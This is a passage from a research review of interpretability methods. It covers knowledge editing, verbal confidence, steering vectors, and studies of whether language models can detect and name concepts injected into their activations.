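In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) tested about 5,000 edits for their effects on other facts. For example, an edit that gives a person a new parent should also give that person new siblings, while unrelated facts about the person should stay the same. The editing methods often failed to make these related changes. In *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), edited models recalled the new facts well but mostly failed multi-step questions that combined them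 with other facts.

One explanation is that the edit only linked a phrase to a new word, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" now leads to "Rome" and little else changes. Another is that the model had learned the consequences as separate facts. Its training text may have included many statements that the Eiffel Tower is in France, in which case it doesn't need to derive the country from the city. Cohen and colleagues found that stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, gave the best results on their benchmark. The models could therefore often draw the conclusion when the prompt contained the fact, which suggests that the edits were at least part of the problem.

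### Confidence and the line break after the answer

Researchers can't look up the right value for a model's confidence as they can the answers to two-step questions or questions about edited facts, but they can still predict where in the text a change should matter. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to rate how likely each answer was to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". At the line break between the answer and the rating request, the model has no information that anyone will ask for a rating. If it still computes its confidence there and stores it for later, changing the activation at the line break should change the rating.

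To test this, researchers took 200 high-confidence answers and replaced the words of each with an average over other answers. The ratings fell to the bottom of the scale. The researchers then restored the original activation at one position and one layer and measured how much of the lost confidence returned. For example, if a rating fell from 0.85 to 0.05 and the restoration raised it to 0.24, the recovery would be about 24%.

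Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3%. Restoring the position right after it recovered −1.4%, which is effectively nothing.

At both positions, the restored activation had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the one it replaced, so a generic disturbance should have had about the same effect at each. Probes could also decode the confidence at both positions. The difference in effect is therefore evidence that the model uses the information at the line break, and doesn't just contain it there.

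The patches differed slightly in size. The patched activation was 6% shorter than the original at the line break and 2% shorter at the next position. The total change, including both length and angle, was roughly 7% of the activation's length at the line break and 5% at the next position. This difference can hardly explain why one patch worked and the other did nothing.

A cosine of 0.999 is weaker evidence that the activations were natural. At these positions, activations from two different questions nearly always have a cosine of at least 0.997, because they share a large common component. The difference between high and low confidence is entirely in the small remainder, and an unnatural change could be there too. In the steering experiments, the stronger setting produced cosines between 0.992 and 0.995, which are outside the natural range, although the paper describes them as within it.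 This objection applies less to the contrast between the two positions, because both patches departed from natural activations to a similar degree.

Restoring the activation at the line break may also restore information about the answer itself, so Kumaran and colleagues moved that activation from one question (the donor) to another (the recipient). Some donors had the same confidence as the recipient and others had a different confidence, but both kinds brought in a foreign answer. The recipients were the same for both kinds of donor, and the questions and answers were matched by length. Donors with a different confidence shifted the rating toward their own confidence, beyond the disturbance caused by donors with the same confidence. This makes it very unlikely that the line break stores only the content of the answer, a possibility that restoring a single position can't rule out.

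If the model retrieves its confidence from the line break, preventing the last position from attending to the line break should disturb the rating, but with the original prompt this had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suspected that the information was reaching the last position indirectly, through the more than one hundred tokens in between. With a much shorter prompt, blocking the same attention changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for a control.

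All of these experiments measure only one output, the rating. The line break could store something related to confidence, such as how familiar the topic is, and the rating would still change with it. It would help to test a second consequence, for example whether the same change also makes the model more likely to answer instead of abstaining.

### Concepts or answer probabilities

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that the directions researchers label "correct", "safe" or "unbiased" follow the model's distribution over answers. An answer basin contains all the texts that give the same answer. If a model writes "JFK" with probability 0.4 and "John F. Kennedy" with probability 0.3, the answer's total probability is 0.7. Models often give good answers a high probability, so a direction for probability will usually look like a direction for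 quality.

To separate correctness from probability, researchers trained probes to recognize correct answers. They trained some probes only on pairs in which the correct answer was more probable than the wrong one, and others only on pairs in which it was less probable. They compared both with a baseline that chooses the answer whose words have the highest average log-probability. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, probes trained on the first kind of pair did better than the baseline, and probes trained on the second kind did worse. The researchers also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to recognize the more probable one. On a science test, such a probe for Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline.

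Steering gave a similar result in Gemma-3-4B-PT, the only model in which it was tested. Adding the average difference between correct and wrong answers to the activations favored whichever answer was already more probable, even when it was wrong.

This is strong evidence that the vector doesn't simply mean "correct" as the researchers defined it. But labels reflect what people know, which can differ from what a model has learned, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out. The model may represent its preferred answer as the correct one, and a direction for what the model represents as correct would then reverse in the same cases. Testing models instructed to answer falsely could separate the two explanations, because their most probable answer need not be the one they represent as correct.

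The hypothesis could also apply to the line break. Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures of the answer's log-probability together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while the activation explained another 38%. However, these measures cover only the wording the model produced, not other wordings of the same answer. A fairer comparison would sample many answers to each question and group them by meaning.

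A vector meant to make the subject plural is easy to test by applying it to sentences with singular and plural subjects. If it only strengthens the model's current preference, it would make "locks" more likely after a singular subject and "lock" more likely after a plural one. If it makes the subject plural, it should make "lock" more likely after both.

### Steering strength and random directions

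A dose-response curve shows how an effect changes with steering strength, with a sham run as its zero point. Stronger steering should usually produce more of the predicted consequence, but only up to a point. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured this curve for concepts such as Paris, using vectors up to eight times as long as the activation. The effect peaked at low to intermediate strengths, then declined as the model's output deteriorated. A researcher who tried only one strength could have found a large effect or hardly any. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, reports a similar problem with swaps in smaller models, which easily overshoot and require changes to fewer layers.

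The same audit shows how a poor choice of units can create an apparent trend. With a fixed layer and a fixed multiplier, steering seemed to become more effective as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the added vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length across models. The team then set the vector's length as a fraction of the activation's and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts. With these changes, the effect changed by 0.31 per doubling in model size (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73). The data no longer showed a clear trend, although they were compatible with a moderate one.

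Wu, Zhao and Chen conclude that correcting any one of the units, the layer and strength, or the way of measuring the effect is enough to remove the trend. Their follow-up experiment only partly supports this. They varied the units and the layer and strength but used the improved measure throughout, so the experiment can't show whether correcting only the units, or only the layer and strength, would remove the trend. Some of its intervals are also very wide, including one from −2.87 to 4.05.

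They required three results to count a concept as steerable. The Paris direction had to favor words about Paris over words about Tokyo, the Tokyo direction had to do the opposite, and random directions had to do neither. They used five random directions, so a concept's direction that was no better than a random one would still have the largest effect of the six in one case out of six. With 19 random directions, the chance would be one in 20.

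Equal length isn't enough to make a random direction a fair control, because a network may respond weakly to directions along which its activations hardly vary. Matching the controls by their effect on the output would be stricter. The direction for Tokyo is also a stricter control than a random one, since it comes from real activations and should have the opposite effect.

A steering vector could also pass the test just by raising the probability of a few words. The words used for scoring Paris were "Paris", "France", "Eiffel" and "French", and some of the sentences used to build the vector also named the concept. To strengthen construct validity, the audit suggests leaving the name out of those sentences and looking for effects other than words.

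### Passing through the right values in between

When a variable has more than two values, researchers can check for coherence by changing it gradually. As they change Tuesday into Friday, the model's answer should pass through Wednesday and Thursday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on Llama 3.1 8B, with questions like "What day is four days after Monday?". The model's activations for the seven days form a loop. Steering in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbors, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. Steering along the loop moved the answer through the days in order.

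Geometry explains the jumps. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the center and between 0.8 and 1.2 from every day. No ordinary question produces an activation there, so an incoherent transition can mean that the path was wrong even if both endpoints were right.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the loop through the average activation for each day, so a path along it from Tuesday to Friday has to pass close to the averages for Wednesday and Thursday. This partly guarantees a coherent transition. Their test in the opposite direction is more informative. They searched for activations that would make the output change naturally, and the resulting path followed the loop's curve.

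### How much several successes are worth

Predictions lose their value if researchers choose them after seeing the results. The audit also looked for single neurons that respond to one concept. On the data used to select them, the best neurons separated the concept from other text by about six standard deviations. On new data, the separation fell to about two, and some neurons did worse than those selected for meaningless concepts. Using separate data for selection and testing, the remedy for double dipping, also works for predicted consequences, as long as researchers write them down before the test.

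Researchers also need a rule for how many trials to run. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives a formula by which 738 trials are enough to estimate a success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, if researchers fix the number in advance. If they check after every trial and may stop at any point, the simplest method that remains valid gives a margin of about 11 points after 738 trials. The paper also describes a more efficient method, which needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials in its experiments.

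Even with fresh data, several successful predictions may provide no more evidence than one. Suppose the probability that an intervention hit the variable is initially 0.2, and each predicted consequence appears with probability 0.8 if it hit and 0.3 if it missed. The initial odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each independent success multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, so three raise them to about 4.74, a probability of 0.83.

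Now suppose the three consequences share one cause. In the sentence about the boy, they might be "lock" in place of "locks", "themselves" in place of "himself", and "they" in place of "he". A vector that just favors plural words would produce all three. Once we have seen one, the other two add no evidence, and the probability is only 0.40.

| Result | Probability that the intervention hit the variable |
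|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.20 |
| Three successes with one shared cause | 0.40 |
| Three independent successes | 0.83 |
| Three independent successes and one independent failure | 0.58 |
| One success that a miss would produce only 5% of the time | 0.80 |

These inputs are invented, but the comparison suggests how to choose tests: one prediction that would rarely come true by accident is nearly as useful as three that are more likely to. For the boy with the keys, a good test is to ask "Did more than one person open the door?", because a vector that only favors plural words probably wouldn't change the answer from "no" to "yes".

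## Asking the model what was changed

A question like "Did more than one person open the door?" tests a consequence of changing a variable. Researchers can also ask the model about the change itself, such as whether anyone has altered its activations and how. This doesn't require a theory of what else the variable affects, and when the text never mentions the concept, the model's answer may be the only readout.

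### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model can report what was changed. The test used concept injection, which steers the model with a vector made from a single word. To make the vector for "bread", Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. In the test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half of the trials, then asked: "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection lasted from just before this question to the end of the reply.

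A second language model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Without the ordering requirement, a model steered toward bread could pass by writing about bread and then inferring the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine production models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer (about two-thirds of the way through the network). The other models succeeded less often. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 sham runs, so their true false-alarm rates are probably below 3%. Models without post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) often reported injections in sham runs, and none had a success rate above its own false-alarm rate.

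Lindsey also tested whether the concept vectors simply make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes". They did not do so on 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", such as "Are you a human?" Random vectors had to be much longer than the concept vectors to have any effect, and even then they produced a report in only 9 of 100 trials.

### Removing the injection before the question

In this setup, the vector is still present while the model answers, so it can act on the answer directly. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) avoided this by steering Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct only while it processed a first message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector, asked about the injection, and measured the probability that the model would answer "yes". Any information about the injection could reach the answer only through attention to the earlier positions.

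With a plain prompt, the injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a transformer could access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The injection did not change answers to questions with an obvious answer, but it shifted answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Part of the effect may therefore come from the injection shifting uncertain answers in general.

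On Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory text unexpectedly lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The Qwen model did about as well when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues wrongly described the change as fine-tuning of its weights, so its "yes" is weak evidence of what kind of change took place.

In the test for content, the model had to pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Its choice was read from a late layer, because the signal faded before the output. The choice carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected concept with the explanatory text, and 1.66 bits with the best prompt. Perfect identification would be 3.17 bits, and one bit halves the number of candidates. Under the best prompt, the choice was right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and never for "cats" or "bread".

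Before these tests, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues confirmed that ordinary steering with the "cats" vector makes the model write about cats. So a vector can have the intended effect on what a model writes even when the model fails to identify the vector. A model's failure to identify an intervention is therefore only weak evidence that the intervention didn't change the intended variable.

### A default answer of "no"

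*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma3-27B arrives at its answer. The team used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to split the MLPs' computation into features. In later layers, they found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" and are most active when nobody has injected anything. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to particular kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates, which makes "yes" more likely.

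Two patching experiments support this account. When the team kept the injection but reset the 200 strongest gates to their values from a run without it, the share of replies that reported an injection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injected run into a normal one, up to 25.1% of replies reported an injection that had never happened. The team also tested whether the model could name the concept when its reply started with "Yes, I detect an injected thought". Resetting the gates lowered its accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming relies mostly on other parts of the network.

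The team also found evidence that injections don't simply push the model toward answering "yes". If every injection worked by moving the activation along one "yes" direction, a vector and its negative should have opposite effects. The team took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between their vectors, in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered reports. A single "yes" direction can't explain these reports, but they could come from a mechanism that responds to unusual activations in general.

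How often the model reports an injection also depends on how readily it talks about itself. Removing the direction that controls refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The injected vectors were the same in both cases, so the report rate doesn't measure how completely an injection changed its target.

### Detecting an anomaly without reading its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models often reported an injection but named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple". They found no relation between the wrong names and the injected concepts, though one would be expected if the models could partly identify the concepts. The wrong names were mostly common words for concrete, pleasant things.

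They also stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began its reply. The model reported injections about as often as before, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct concept names also came later in the reply than wrong ones. It seems that the model first registers a disturbance, and that continued steering then makes it more likely to write the injected word.

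At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to answer "yes" when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. Even at the layers where this was rarer, under one setting it reported the feeling of having hands in 29% of coherent replies and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. These rates were lower than those for the real question at the same layers, so a bias toward "yes" explains some of the reports but probably not all. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) also found that injections shift models toward affirmative answers, which confounds any test that asks only for "yes" or "no".

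*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the original test, often classified these trials as injections. They still could not distinguish these trials from injections when given "manipulation of the text" as a third answer. Gemma-3-27B also failed the three-way version.

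This is good evidence that the reports don't specifically track injections. It matters less if the aim is to check which concept is active, because a prompt about bread and a bread vector may both make the model represent bread. A report could then be right about the concept but wrong about its source. The "apple" answers are a bigger problem for that aim, because they are wrong about the concept.

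### Open-Weight Masked Introspection

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, combined more controls than the earlier studies. The project made over 78,000 measurements on eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara gave each model ordinary benchmark questions, altered a residual-stream activation, an attention head or an SAE feature, and asked whether its computation had changed. The design compares the answers with three others:

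- answers in sham runs, to catch a model that always reports a change;
- answers after a random change with the same impact, to catch a model that reports any disturbance;
- answers from an unaltered copy that receives only the visible text, to catch reports that an outside reader could have produced.

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the answer from a random intervention run is a stronger sign of a change than the answer from a random sham run, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the "yes" rates in intervention and sham runs, so a model that says "yes" after 20% of injections and never in sham runs would score 0.60.

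Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Ferrara calculates that the advantage over guessing is less than 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. But all of these pairs come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. A second set of tests, with 1,113 pairs, added Gemma-2-9B and again found no detection, with an AUROC of 0.504. The other five models contributed only 10 to 88 usable pairs each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate ability in them.

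The narrow bound also depends on how Ferrara treated unreadable answers, which were more common after interventions. The main analysis drops them. Counting them as "no evidence of a change" moves the result below chance, and much further from chance than it was in the main analysis. Neither method shows any sign of detection, but the bound understates the uncertainty.

Only some of the controls worked as planned. Ferrara tried to adjust the strength of the random change so that it altered the next-word probabilities as much as the intervention did. The impact matched to within about 1% for Qwen2.5-7B, but for Mistral the random change had about 40% too much impact. For the other six models, Ferrara matched only the size of the vector.

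The text-only observer was supposed to be the best of a copy of the same model, a stronger model and a trained classifier, but the main experiments used only the copy. In runs where the question came before the model had written anything, the copy had only the prompt as evidence. These gaps would matter a great deal for a positive result, but they matter little for a null one, because reports that don't beat sham runs would not pass a stricter test either.

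Singh and colleagues show why a check against the text is necessary. In an earlier experiment by another group, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A linear probe given only the word vectors from before the first layer did at least as well, so success at this task doesn't require access to later activations.

### What the activations and the stated confidence revealed

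Ferrara also trained linear probes to tell intervention runs from sham runs. On new activations from the altered layer, their accuracy was 95.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% for Mistral, and at the deeper layers tested it was 100%. Ferrara concludes that the information is present but doesn't reach the report. However, the probes were applied either to the altered activation or to later layers, where the residual stream carries the change, so they mainly confirm that the activation changed and don't show that the models use the information.

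Qwen2.5-7B denied any change in all 94 readable intervention runs and all 96 sham runs. But its average stated confidence in that answer was 0.62 after interventions and 0.86 in sham runs. Using confidence to distinguish the two kinds of run gave an AUROC of 0.647, the highest of eight models. The 95% interval, 0.572 to 0.723, treats the 190 answers as independent although they come from only 24 benchmark items, so the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests. The interventions were also compared only with sham runs, and a generic disturbance might lower confidence just as much.

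GLM-4-9B reported a change in 7% of intervention runs and 5% of sham runs, but in 38% of runs with a random vector. Its answers therefore responded to some internal changes, but not to the ones Ferrara was testing. This fits the view that such reports reflect disturbance, although the random vector was not matched for impact in this model.

### Why the results differ

The table gives the rates from these studies, which are not strictly comparable, partly because Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent replies and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured probabilities instead of counting replies.

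| Model | Reports a change | Also names the concept | Reports a change in sham runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | at least 20% | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4–54%, depending on layer | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4–32%, depending on layer | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B, strength 2 | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain prompt | 0.3% | not measured | 0.2% |
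| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, explanatory text | 39.9% | not measured | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Ferrara) | 0% | no concept injected | 0% |
| Mistral-7B (Ferrara) | 95% | no concept injected | 90% |

Ferrara's null result and the positive findings can both be right. The open models in the table that detected injected concepts have at least 27 billion parameters, while Ferrara's largest had 15 billion. The interventions also differed, because zeroing an activation or weakening an attention head does not introduce a concept. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 detected random vectors less readily than concept vectors. But at a suitable strength, it detected the negatives of concept vectors, which also have no obvious meaning, about as well as the originals. So the lack of a concept may not explain why Ferrara's interventions were harder to detect.

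The answer format may also have contributed. Ferrara required answers in a fixed data format, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B but not in the larger Qwen3-235B. None of the studies tested Ferrara's interventions on the larger models, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

### Models trained to report injections

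Training can make the reports far more reliable. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models on injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model detected 95.5% of the new injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. The weakest detected 43.3%. In the gate-features study, training only a single vector that is added in every run raised Gemma3-27B's detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points.

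Ferrara trained Qwen2.5-7B to report when a random direction had replaced part of its activations. The trained model reported every replacement across 100 new directions and raised no false alarms in 100 sham runs. This positive control shows that the procedure can detect an accurate report when a model gives one.

These reporters learn whatever distinction their labels make. Rivera and Africa trained their models to treat random vectors as no injection, and one of them rejected 94% of such vectors. Ferrara's model learned to treat them as injections and reported them every time. For vectors made by other methods, the detection rate in Rivera and Africa's model was at least 89% if their cosine with the type used in training was about 0.8 or higher, and at most 9% if it was below 0.3.

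The labels record which vector the researchers added, but nobody checked independently what the model then represented. Suppose we train a model to answer "plural" whenever we add our number vector at "boy". If the vector tracks spelling instead, the model can still get a perfect score by recognizing the vector, so the score wouldn't show that the subject's number had changed.

Naming new concepts is harder to explain this way, because the model never had a label for those vectors. The vectors must contain something that leads to the right word, but that could be a representation of the concept or just a tendency to produce the word.

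### The circle in grading a report

Untrained models raise the same problem. To grade a report, researchers compare it with the word from which they made the vector. They thereby assume that the vector carries that concept, so a correct report can't also prove that it does. This is another case of circular validation. For the "bread" vector, the grade can be misleading in either direction:

| What the injection did | The model's answer | Grade |
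|---|---|---|
| Made the model represent bread | "bread" | right |
| Made the model represent bread | "apple" | wrong |
| Made the model represent kitchens | "kitchens" | wrong, although the report is accurate |
| Only made the word "bread" more likely | "bread" | right, although the concept is missing |

Lindsey acknowledges that the vectors may have other meanings for the model. The last row is a particular concern because Lindsey recorded the activations when the model was about to write about the word. This case remains possible even if the model reports the injection before naming the concept, since a detector of unusual activations could produce the "yes" and a tendency to write the word could then supply the name.

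Another of Lindsey's experiments partly avoids the problem, because the model doesn't have to name anything. Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. It did so less often if Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector at an earlier sentence than if the injected vector was for a random other word. Injecting the "bread" vector after the word had no such effect. A generic disturbance or a bias toward "yes" would not explain the difference between the two vectors. But the result doesn't distinguish the concept of bread from a plan to say "bread".

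To avoid this circularity, researchers need evidence about the vector that doesn't come from the model's reports or from the word used to label it. They could make one vector from texts that describe bread without naming it, and another that only raises the probability of the word "bread". If the first leads to correct reports and the second doesn't, the reports probably depend on the concept. They could also rebuild the vector with a different set of 100 comparison words and check whether the reports stay the same.

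Words with two meanings would allow a stricter test. A vector for the animal and a vector for the baseball equipment could both lead to the answer "bat", but only the first should make the model add that the thing it detected has wings. Researchers should first confirm what each vector means by checking that it has the predicted effects in tasks that don't mention injections, and then leave the vectors unchanged while they collect reports.

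Once that evidence exists, researchers no longer need the model's reports to check those particular vectors. They can use the reports to measure how well the model reports a change whose content is known. They could then use its reports to check other interventions, assuming the model reports those equally well. The experiments with injected nouns don't establish that it does so for changes to the subject's number or to the model's confidence.
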